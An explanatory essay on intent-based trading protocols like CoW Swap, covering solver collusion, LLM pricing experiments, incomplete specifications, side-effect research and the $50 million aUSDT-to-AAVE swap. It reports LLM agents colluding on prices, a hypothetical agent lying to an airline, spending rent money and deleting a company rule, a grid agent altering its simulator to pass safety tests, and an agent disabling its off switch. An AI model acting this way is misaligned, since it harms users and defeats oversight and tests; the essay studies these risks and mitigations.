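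Max Holloway of the research firm Xenophon Labs developed the second-price idea into a full proposal, with funding from CoW's team. The protocol would pay the winner its estimated cost plus the margin by which its solution beat the runner-up's. In *A 2nd Price Solver Competition*, Holloway says this design has "moderate collusion resistance". On past data, a few batches would have produced enormous payments, so the proposal caps the margin payment at 0.312 ETH, a limit that about 0.7% of batches would reach. If the solver who would have been runner-up agreed not to bid, colluding solvers could still have drawn up to 0.312 ETH per batch from the protocol. CoW's later cap of about 0.012 ETH made this collusion much less profitable.

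In experiments with simple learning programs, second-price auctions produced more competitive bids than first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Each of the 1,000 experiments lasted a million auctions. Bids settled at the competitive level, just below 1, under second-price rules, but averaged 0.24 under first-price rules.

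Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one program tries a higher bid. A first-price winner pays what it bid, so it learns to bid just enough to win, and both bids tend to return to a similar low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so it gains nothing by lowering that bid. When first-price bidders were also told the lowest bid that would have won, they bid competitively, because each program could calculate that its old low bid would now lose. In the grim-trigger model, by contrast, more information makes collusion easier.

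### What is on record about real solvers

CoW's participants have discussed collusion mostly as a future risk. *CIP-Draft: Align Solver Rewards with Protocol Revenue*, a 2025 proposal from the solver side, warned of "off-chain solver auctions", in which solvers would hold their own auction in private and send CoW only the winning bid. With no second bid to compare it against, the winner could claim the maximum reward every time. The draft suggested giving solvers 25% of the surplus whenever CoW charged a fee on it.

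One reply called the concern valid but said the change would not help, because a lone solver could still execute at users' limit prices and keep everything above them. It also argued that if a cartel reduced the surplus, a new solver could profit by breaking it, so the risk should stay low "so long as entry is easy". Entry to CoW is not especially easy, because a new solver needs approval, a bond, and software good enough to beat the incumbents. The threat of entry probably deters collusion best for common pairs, where many firms already have the software, and worst for obscure tokens.

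In 2025 Barter, then CoW's top solver, bought the code of its competitor Copium Capital, which is the nearest thing to a documented loss of competition. Copium was good at obtaining prices from professional trading firms, while Barter specialised in liquidity pools. Barter's chief executive, Nikita Ovchinnik, hoped to win more than 50% of CoW's market, according to Blockworks' *Barter buys rival solver codebase to expand CoW Swap dominance*. CoW's team said it was not its role to decide how the market should consolidate.

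When Barter acquired its competitor Copium, Copium's staff did not join Barter and planned to keep building independently. DL News' *Ethereum’s solver wars heat up as $19bn Barter acquires competitor Copium* noted that the deal still left one fewer solver. Ovchinnik replied that solvers specialise in different kinds of trade, so Barter's success would not suppress the others. Solvers can specialise without colluding, but a cartel that divided up the token pairs would produce the same pattern of winners.

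By Zhang's figures, Barter's average market share fell by about 19 percentage points after the December 2025 reform, while Rizzolver and two smaller solvers gained, so Barter did not take over the market. This is weak evidence against a stable cartel, which would probably not have let its largest member lose so much so quickly.

Two firms handled over 90% of volume on UniswapX, where *RediSwap* (2024) found that solvers filled more than 84% of orders from their own assets. It argues that these solvers have reason to fill orders at the limit price instead of looking for the best one. The falling price should prevent this if a rival is ready to accept earlier. If no rival is ready, the user gets a poor price even without collusion.

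The lack of a proven case is not very reassuring, because a private agreement leaves no record on the blockchain and low bids have innocent explanations. CoW could slash the bonds of colluding solvers for harming users, but someone would first have to show that they had colluded. A sudden jump in surplus when a new solver entered the market, with no change in costs, would be stronger evidence of collusion.

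### Language models that set prices

Large language models could make tacit coordination more common, because they need no long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself but not communicate with the other agent. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

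With a unit cost of $1, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92. In 21 runs with a prompt that mentioned winning sales by pricing lower, the final prices averaged $1.69. In another 21 runs with a prompt that stressed profit, the final prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly level.

To test the cause, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In 3,024 such tests, prices rose by about 4 cents on average. When they repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, prices averaged $1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

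Keppo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied the number and type of sellers:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| Two LLMs with unequal access to price data | 7% |
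| One LLM and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large and one smaller LLM | 21% |

Five sellers priced nearly competitively, which is encouraging for CoW, although many of its orders attract bids from only some of its solvers. UniswapX is closer to the top row because it has two dominant firms. A large model paired with a smaller one took longer to reach a high price, but then the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

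Whether LLM sellers keep prices high also depends on how firms deploy them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market, as in a solver auction. LLMs that saw a full record of both sellers' prices and set one price every round kept prices high. LLMs that saw only a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. When the two kinds competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

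In the same market, most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Those that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds, or about three and a half months at one auction every 15 seconds. Programs that used their rivals' prices settled within 10,000 rounds, or less than two days. Seeing rivals' prices makes conventional programs compete sooner, but it is part of what lets LLMs keep prices high.

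### Bidding, chatting and replacing a seller

Fish and colleagues also ran first-price auctions between two LLMs that valued the item equally. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so together they kept 23% that would have gone to the auctioneer if they had competed. When told instead that higher bids win more often, each made only 0.6%. All the bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won, the same information that had made the Q-learning programs competitive.

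*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* tests a setting closer to UniswapX. LLMs that could not communicate decided when to accept a payout in repeated Dutch auctions. They coordinated on high payouts when there were few bidders and competed normally when there were more, as the paper's version of the repeated-auction condition predicts.

Models that can message each other sometimes explicitly agree to fix prices. In the trading simulation of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. One seller proposed that everyone ask 63, the most any buyer would pay. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found more collusion when sellers could exchange messages, and more with GPT-4.1 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But sellers who colluded more frequently earned less overall, presumably because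 they lost sales.

Newcomers may not restore competition. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a pilot in which pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents played 30 rounds of the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. Collusion formed in three of five markets, and prices in the other two were above the monopoly level. When the researchers replaced one or both agents, the newcomers started near the highest price they had been told customers would pay, so prices rose. In a solver auction, a newcomer that demanded so much would lose, but the incumbents would have no reason to bid more.

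None of these experiments involved real solvers. In most of them, the agents faced the same costs and demand in every round, which makes it easy to settle on a price. A solver's costs change with each order, and its rivals cannot see them, so a low bid could result from an attempt to coordinate or just from a bad route.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

CoW's software compares bids by calculating a score. In a wider market, an AI agent might choose between offers that differ in wording, quality and terms as well as price. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is Microsoft's open-source simulation for studying such markets. Some AI agents act for customers, and search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay. Other agents act for the businesses. Because the customers and businesses are invented, researchers can measure how much the customers gain and whether sellers can manipulate the buying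 agents.

Competition pushes sellers to make better offers only if the buyer notices which offer is better. If an agent favours offers for some irrelevant reason, sellers will compete on that instead of on price. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shoppers. Customers pay more, even though the sellers are still rivals and nobody has agreed to anything. A signed limit price would cap how much customers could overpay in such a market, but it wouldn't make the agent choose well.

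### Does diversity prevent collusion?

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily avoid collusion even among extremely capable AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument by asking what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. One answer is to give different systems opposed roles, such as one that proposes a plan and another that gains by finding its flaws. People can also restrict communication, or rerun a system from a saved state to see how it behaves when a partner defects. If some arrangements prevent collusion, the claim that advanced AIs would always collude is false. This does not show that an ordinary market is one of those arrangements, since two sellers both gain from a high price, unlike a proposer and its critic, whose interests conflict.

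Critics reply that many supposedly separate AI systems will be copies of a few models. Copies share dispositions, so they may settle on the same high price without signalling. They may also reason that whatever one of them decides, the other probably will too. Suppose two solvers expect to make the same choice with probability q. If both hold back, each earns S/2; if only one undercuts, it earns S; if both undercut, they earn roughly nothing. The expected value of holding back is then qS/2, and that of undercutting is (1 − q)S, so holding back is better whenever q is above two thirds, even in a single auction that will never be repeated. This reasoning works only if a solver treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, which many decision theorists reject. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies a more ordinary version, in which two sellers use the same model and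 the model tends to recommend high prices.

The experiments support Drexler only for some kinds of diversity. Differences in patience, data or learning method brought prices much closer to the competitive level, but a difference in model size had almost no effect. Fish and colleagues also paired GPT-4 agents with different prompts. The agent whose prompt stressed profit charged less than when it faced an agent with the same prompt, but both agents still charged more than the competitive price. To keep AI solvers competitive, the people running a protocol would therefore need to know which models the solvers run and what data they see, neither of which is visible in a bid.

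## What happens to the things a constraint leaves out?

Colluding solvers take money from the user through the price, which the order does describe. The order leaves out almost everything else the user cares about. In the 10 ETH example, it has no field forbidding the solver from touching the user's other tokens or reading the user's email. The user doesn't need one, because the solver can reach only the tokens that the signed order offers for sale.

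Even the Barter and GlueX thefts didn't affect users' tokens. A short constraint is reasonably safe in DeFi mainly because the solver's authority is narrow. An AI agent with a mailbox, a bank login or a code repository can access far more, and a similarly short constraint leaves most of it unprotected.

### Getting to a meeting by 9:00 for under $400

In this invented example, Dana has a meeting in another city tomorrow. She asks an AI agent to get her there by 9:00 for under $400. It can use her mailbox, her bank account and the repository that holds her employer's travel-booking software. The constraint C(s, s′) is true if Dana is at the meeting by 9:00 and has spent less than $400. All of these results satisfy it:

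| What the agent uses | What it does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A booking site | Books a $45 overnight coach that arrives at 8:50 | Dana hasn't slept |
| Mailbox | Writes to her clients in her name and moves the meeting to a café near her home | The clients are annoyed |
| Mailbox | Tells an airline that she is going to a funeral, and gets a $310 fare | She has lied to the airline |
| Bank account | Pays for a $370 flight with the money for her rent | The rent payment bounces |
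| Code repository | Deletes the rule against last-minute fares, then books one for $380 | Every employee can now break the rule |

Dana could add a clause to rule out each of these outcomes, but only if she thought of it beforehand. The agent can produce them without any ill will, because a bounced rent payment is no worse under the constraint than a paid one.

### The frame problem

Early AI researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a program represents 20 actions and 500 facts, and each action changes 3 of the facts. Describing what changes takes 60 statements, but describing what stays the same takes 20 × 497 = 9,940. The STRIPS planner didn't need those 9,940 statements because it was built on the assumption that an action changes only the facts listed in its description.

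That shortcut helps a program predict what its actions will do, but not which changes its user would mind. Dana's agent may predict that her rent payment will bounce and still have no indication that she would mind. She can't solve the problem by adding "and change nothing else", because any trip changes her bank balance, her evening and the number of seats left on the plane.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare two tasks in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A robot crossing a room should avoid breaking a vase in its path, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also stop the robot from making the omelette.

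### When optimising an incomplete goal makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving things out can be arbitrarily costly. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so they cannot all keep rising.
- The agent's objective, called the proxy, covers only some of the attributes and never changes.
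- The agent pushes the proxy as high as possible, and may lower any other attribute to do so.

They use the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and quality. Suppose those two start at 1 and the other two at 7:

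| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises in every row, while true utility peaks at 20 and ends below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

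Here the loss is small because diversity and well-being stop at zero. If an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the loss can exceed any limit. Take a measured attribute x and an unmeasured one y, where each extra unit of x costs one unit of y, and let true utility be:

U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ.

At x = y = 0, utility is −2. Raising x to 5 lowers utility to about −148, and raising x to 10 lowers it to about −22,000. The theorem's exact condition is that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for unlimited harm of this kind.

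Each escape route removes one of the assumptions:

| Assumption removed | What happens instead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is incomplete | It covers everything the person values | Nobody can write the full list |
| The agent may lower other attributes | They stay fixed, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain | Someone has to identify and protect them |
| The proxy never changes | The person revises it as the world changes | The person has to notice problems in time |

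A token allowance is a practical way to keep other attributes fixed, because the solver can't spend tokens the user hasn't listed.

Revising the proxy works if the person always targets the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, this ratio is 1/(2 × value) for each attribute. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so the person should target revenue and quality first. When all four attributes reach 5, the ratios are equal and the person should stop the agent. The guarantee also assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for the person to react. A wasteful agent could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

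### Meeting a constraint without maximising

The theorem is about an agent that maximises its proxy. A plain constraint doesn't require maximising, so it removes the pressure to sacrifice other things, but it doesn't protect them. For Dana's agent, a $380 flight is as good as a $45 coach, so it has no reason to keep searching once it finds the flight. If the recommendation service needed only a proxy of 10, it could stop at the best row of the table. But it could also reach 10 with revenue and quality at 5 and the other two at zero, for a true utility of only 10.

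A very tight constraint brings back much of the pressure. If Dana allows only $50, the comfortable flights no longer qualify, but the strange solutions still do. Competition has a similar effect. CoW's solvers compete to maximise a score within the user's constraint, which is mostly safe because their authority is narrow. If agents with access to Dana's accounts competed to offer the cheapest trip, an agent that booked the coach would beat one that booked the flight, and an agent that lied about the funeral might too.

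Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a very capable maximiser safe. They study objectives that score outcomes, as opposed to actions, which is close to the difference between outcome constraints and instructions. Their lower bound has the form:

information needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D measures, in bits, how far acceptable performance exceeds what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If those two performance levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

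A 290-kilobyte file is small, but that figure is a lower bound, so more may be needed. Marklund and colleagues estimate far larger amounts for a coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They argue that grouping similar outcomes wouldn't help enough, but they leave most forms of generalisation to future work. So the size of the problem depends heavily on how well an agent can infer what people want in cases they haven't described.

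One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would probably do little damage, because it couldn't get its code accepted.

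Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy to some limited extent will do better than an uninformed agent. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't specify how much optimisation a designer should allow.

### Asking what the agent may change

A user could answer a few questions instead of listing everything in advance. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the world into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and its quickest path would dirty a carpet. Other paths require it to move boxes or open a door. The robot ignores any feature that no good plan would change, then chooses which of the remaining features to ask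 about.

Suppose Dana's agent may ask one question. A 4:30 train needs no special permission but leaves her 3 hours of sleep. She would get 8 hours if she cancelled dinner and flew tonight, or 6 if she borrowed a colleague's car. If the agent asks about the dinner, the worst case is that she can't cancel it but could have borrowed the car, so she loses 3 hours of sleep she could have had. If it asks about the car, the worst case is that she can't borrow it but could have cancelled dinner, so she loses 5. The agent should therefore ask about the dinner. Choosing the question with the smallest worst-case loss is called minimax regret.

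In simulated rooms with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search. But the agent needs a complete model of the world, and the number of plans it has to compute can grow exponentially with the number of relevant features. It also can't lock a feature that its model doesn't include, so it will never ask about the clients' goodwill if nobody has put it in the model.

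Sometimes every workable plan changes something the user hasn't approved. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions to the user as possible. Even so, a user who has to answer thirty questions about a flight may save no effort by having someone else book it.

### Charging the agent for side effects

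Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the features. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b).

Here b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot will walk around the vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. It will still break eggs for the omelette, because the reward for making one is large.

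If the baseline is the state at the start of the task, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a robot took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. A robot that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

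Relative reachability measures the departure from the baseline as the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states, and the agent could still reach 900 of them if it did nothing. If booking a refundable flight keeps all 900 reachable, the penalty is zero. If letting the rent payment bounce cuts off 90 of them, the penalty is 90/1,000 = 0.09. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

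Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action a in state s this penalty:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty counts increases as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal better. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the user wants. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated ones were enough.

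An agent that learned by trial and error using a version of the method still disabled its off switch, because it compared the effects of acting and waiting over only one step and the shutdown would have come later. Looking further ahead can fix this if the agent has a good model of what will happen.

Dana's agent would face harder problems. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny simulated worlds. Doing nothing also isn't always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against that baseline wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

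Setting the weight of the penalty is difficult too, because too little allows harm and too much stops the agent from acting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight during use, raising it after each violation and lowering it after safe actions. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as weaker AI models. In tests with AI agents, violation rates came close to their targets, but the method can respond only to detected violations.

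### Keeping to ordinary plans

Many of the bad results in Dana's table are things a human assistant would rarely do. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer uses this fact. It starts with a distribution of plans, such as those people would normally choose, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top 10% or 1%. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that the expected harm from a top-10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the original distribution, and at most 100 times for a top-1% quantilizer.

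The limit holds because picking from the top 1% makes each plan in that group 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If 1 in 10,000 human assistants would lie about a funeral, a top-1% quantilizer would do so at most 1 time in 100. That risk may be acceptable for one trip, but over 100 independent trips the chance of at least one lie could reach 63%. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and their safety depends strongly on the starting distribution.

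An agent that accepts any sufficiently good plan could meet its target by handing the job to a maximiser. A quantilizer would seldom do this if people seldom do, but it also avoids unusual solutions that would be good. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that an agent that copies a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

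A common method for language models, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one that a scoring program rates highest, but that high score may be an error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a safer rule, which samples from the original model's answers that score above a threshold. This is nearly a quantilizer, except that the cutoff is a score instead of a percentage.

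*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer way of choosing among 75 candidate actions, in which a robot usually takes a high-scoring action but not always the highest-scoring one. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. The best setting depended on the kind of scoring error and on whether the aim was to complete more tasks safely or to reduce violations, so the researchers call the method a "modest mitigation".

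### Incomplete contracts and unmeasured work

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people also usually, and perhaps necessarily, fail to cover every situation, because drafting takes time, people make mistakes, and courts can't verify everything. These contracts still work because they rely on law, custom and shared expectations. A human assistant knows not to spend the rent money, even if the contract doesn't mention it, and could expect to be fired for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can use law, custom and shared expectations to interpret an incomplete contract, as people do.

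Language models are trained on a great deal of text about customs and laws, so they may be better at recognising them than the agents researchers had in mind in 2018. But an agent that recognises a custom may still break it if its score depends only on time and price. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract, covering every possible input and output, is infeasible for AI systems, and describes the implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored.

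The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this effect in human workers in 1991. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. In the simplest case, a worker finds all tasks equally tiring, so on a fixed salary the worker is willing to divide the day as the employer asks. Any commission on one task gives the worker a reason to spend the whole day on it, so a fixed salary can be better if the other tasks matter.

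Suppose Dana paid a human assistant $1 for every $10 the fare was below $400. The assistant would earn $2 for booking the $380 flight and $35.50 for booking the overnight coach, with nothing deducted for Dana's lost sleep. CoW's solvers had a similar incentive to skip users' hooks.

### Withholding access

Holmström and Milgrom also considered job design, since an employer can restrict what a worker does as well as change the pay. Dana could give her agent a prepaid card with $400 on it, let it draft emails but not send them, and withhold access to her bank account and the repository. The agent then can't spend the rent money or change the booking rules, and she can stop an email to her clients before it goes out, even if she hadn't foreseen these particular misuses.

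These limits wouldn't stop the agent from booking the coach, and it might still claim the funeral fare if the airline's website has a box to tick. Ordinary accounts also make it hard to grant exactly the right access. Permission to send email, for example, usually covers any message to anyone, whereas CoW's relayer ties each withdrawal to a signed order.

Narrow access also rules out some good solutions. If a storm cancels the flight at midnight, the best plan may be to ask the clients for a 10:00 start. An agent that can only draft the email has to wake Dana to send it.

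## Who writes the constraint, and what if it is wrong?

Dana chose her own limits of 9:00 and $400, but users of intent protocols usually pick two tokens and an amount, let software calculate the minimum they will accept in return, and sign the order. On March 12, 2026, someone signed an order to sell $50.4 million of one token for at least 325 units of another, worth about $36,000 in total. Every contract enforced the order correctly, and the user received slightly more than the minimum.

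### How $50.4 million bought 327 AAVE

The user had deposited USDT, a dollar-pegged token, with the lending service Aave and wanted to exchange this deposit for one in AAVE, Aave's own token. Aave's website passed the order to CoW Protocol. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares the reports that both organisations published two days later. Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* gives the title of CoW DAO's report as *Post Mortem: aUSDT → aAAVE Trade Incident*.

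Three solvers sent quotes. The best ones offered AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, so the user would still have lost about 90%. CoW simulates quotes to verify them, and its software rejected any that needed more than 12 million units of gas, which measures how much computing a transaction uses. CoW later described this limit as legacy code that no longer matched current gas use. The better quotes exceeded the limit, and only solver A's offer of about 329 AAVE passed.

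The ceiling may have mattered less than it seems, because the best route could not have run even if CoW had verified it. That route needed about 20 million gas, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026), and Ethereum limits a single transaction to 16,777,216, according to OpenZeppelin (2026).

Aave's interface then turned the surviving quote into a minimum:

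| Part of the order | Who set it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to sell | The user | 50,432,688 USDT, held as a deposit |
| Quote | Solver A | About 329 AAVE |
| Slippage tolerance | A formula in Aave's interface | 1.21% |
| Minimum | Aave's interface, from the quote and the tolerance | 324.95 AAVE |
| Approval | The user, on a phone | A ticked box and a signature |

At roughly $110 per AAVE, the deposit was worth about 458,000 AAVE, so the signed minimum was 0.07% of the market value. In *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, the blockchain researcher Ehsan1579 (2026) looked for the check that should have caught this. CoW's code accepted a quote as reasonable if its gas cost was positive and it returned more than zero. A later check compared the order with the quote, and the settlement contract compared the payment with the order. None of these checks compared the quote with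 a market price. Aave's interface did, but it only showed a warning and a box to tick.

The auctions made things worse. A solver that CoW calls solver E found a much better route and won two auctions in a row, but never submitted a transaction. It then stopped bidding. CoW had no way to detect this pattern, so the order went to solver B, whose bids had worsened with each auction.

Solver B exchanged the USDT for 17,958 WETH in a large Uniswap pool, then put all of it into a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. That pool keeps the product of its two reserves roughly constant, in this case at about 5,854. With nearly 17,976 WETH in the pool after the trade, only about 0.33 AAVE could remain, so the pool paid out 331.31. By the same formula, allowing for the pool's 0.3% fee, 1% of the WETH would have bought 302 AAVE, so the other 99% bought only 29 more. The order was fill-or-kill,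 so the solver couldn't stop after the first 1%.

About 4 AAVE stayed in the settlement contract, and the user received 327.24 AAVE, 0.7% more than the minimum. CoW calls this excess a surplus. According to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026), Aave engineer Martin Grabina cited the surplus as confirmation that CoW's auction had worked exactly as designed.

Ehsan1579 considers the Uniswap part of the trade normal. But Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* values the WETH it produced at about $38.2 million, which would mean the user had lost $12 million before the money reached SushiSwap. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* (2026) also reports that a bot earned $2.6 million by correcting the Uniswap pool's price, so the Uniswap part was probably quite bad too.

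### Sandwich attack or arbitrage?

The SushiSwap pool now held a large amount of WETH and almost no AAVE. In the next transaction of the same block, a bot sold the pool about 129 AAVE, worth about $14,000 at ordinary prices, for 17,930 WETH. The bot kept about 4,824 ETH and paid 13,088 ETH to Titan, the company that assembled the block, for its transaction's position in the block. Titan received about $35 million in total, including payments from other bots, according to DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000*.

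The evidence points to arbitrage after the user's trade, and the user would have lost about as much without the bot. Rekt and Ehsan1579 both found that nobody had touched the SushiSwap pool earlier in the block. Coin Metrics calls this a sandwich attack, as do reports cited by The Block. Coin Metrics says the bot bought its AAVE on another exchange, Bancor, before the user's trade and sold it afterwards. But it also puts all of the bot's steps in a single transaction, which cannot run both before and after the user's. A purchase on Bancor also wouldn't have moved the price in the SushiSwap pool.

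CoW also suspects a leak. Solver B had submitted the transaction through a private channel, but the website Etherscan gave it a label that normally appears only on transactions seen publicly before they enter a block. A leak would help explain how bots responded within the same block, but the route caused the bad price.

### What the user agreed to

Aave's and CoW's reports agree that the contracts worked. Aave's report blames an illiquid market. It adds that the interface displayed "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%, which the user did, according to Aave's records. CoW's report admits that "technically correct is not the ceiling we should be building toward" and covers more of the failures on its own side, including the gas ceiling and solver E.

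The price the user saw is less clear. CoW puts the quote at about 329 AAVE, but Grabina said the order's quote field showed fewer than 140. In a second analysis, which Flashbots summarises, Ehsan argues that the interface showed an optimistic quote while submitting a materially different order. If so, the user approved a trade that didn't match the one on the screen, although the warning should still have stopped most people.

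The slippage setting may have been falsely reassuring. A tolerance of 1.21% is ordinary, but it applied to a quote that was already 99.9% below the market, as Aave acknowledged in a report described in yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*. DeFi Rate suggests that a warning in dollars, such as "you will receive approximately $35,000 for $50,000,000", would have been clearer than a percentage.

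Rekt reports a poll of 657 people in which about 44% blamed the interface, 41% the user and 15% the protocol. Whoever was to blame, the user's approval was supposed to be an independent check on the software, and it failed. This is only one case, and most people would presumably read a warning about $50 million more carefully than this user did. But in almost every intent trade, the user approves a minimum they haven't worked out themselves.

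A limit price is meant to protect users from solvers, but here a solver supplied the quote that set it. A bidding ring could exploit the same weakness by quoting low, though no ring was needed in this case. A minimum based on an outside price feed, like the one in CoW's Milkman orders, would have been hundreds of thousands of AAVE. No solver could have met it, so the order would have expired and the user would have kept the deposit.

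### How to measure a specification

A constraint can be wrong by rejecting results the user wants or by accepting results the user doesn't want. Let R be the set of end states the user would be happy with. A constraint is sound if it accepts every state in R, and complete if it rejects every state outside R. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a constraint that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete.

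A user gives the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 with the request "remove all numbers that occur more than once from this list". In this example, the user wants both 2s gone, so the right answer is 1, 3, 4. The table shows the results of testing four possible conditions on that answer and on four wrong answers: 1, 2, 3, 4; 4, 3, 1; 1, 3; and an empty list.

| Condition on the output | Accepts the right answer? | Wrong answers rejected |
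|---|---|---|
| No number appears twice | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| It contains exactly the numbers that appear once in the input | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Each different number in the input appears exactly once | No | 3 of 4 |
| It lists the numbers that appear once in the input, in their original order | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The first condition sounds sensible but would accept an empty list. The second would accept an answer in the wrong order. The third would reject correct work because it precisely states a different request, which is to keep one copy of each number.

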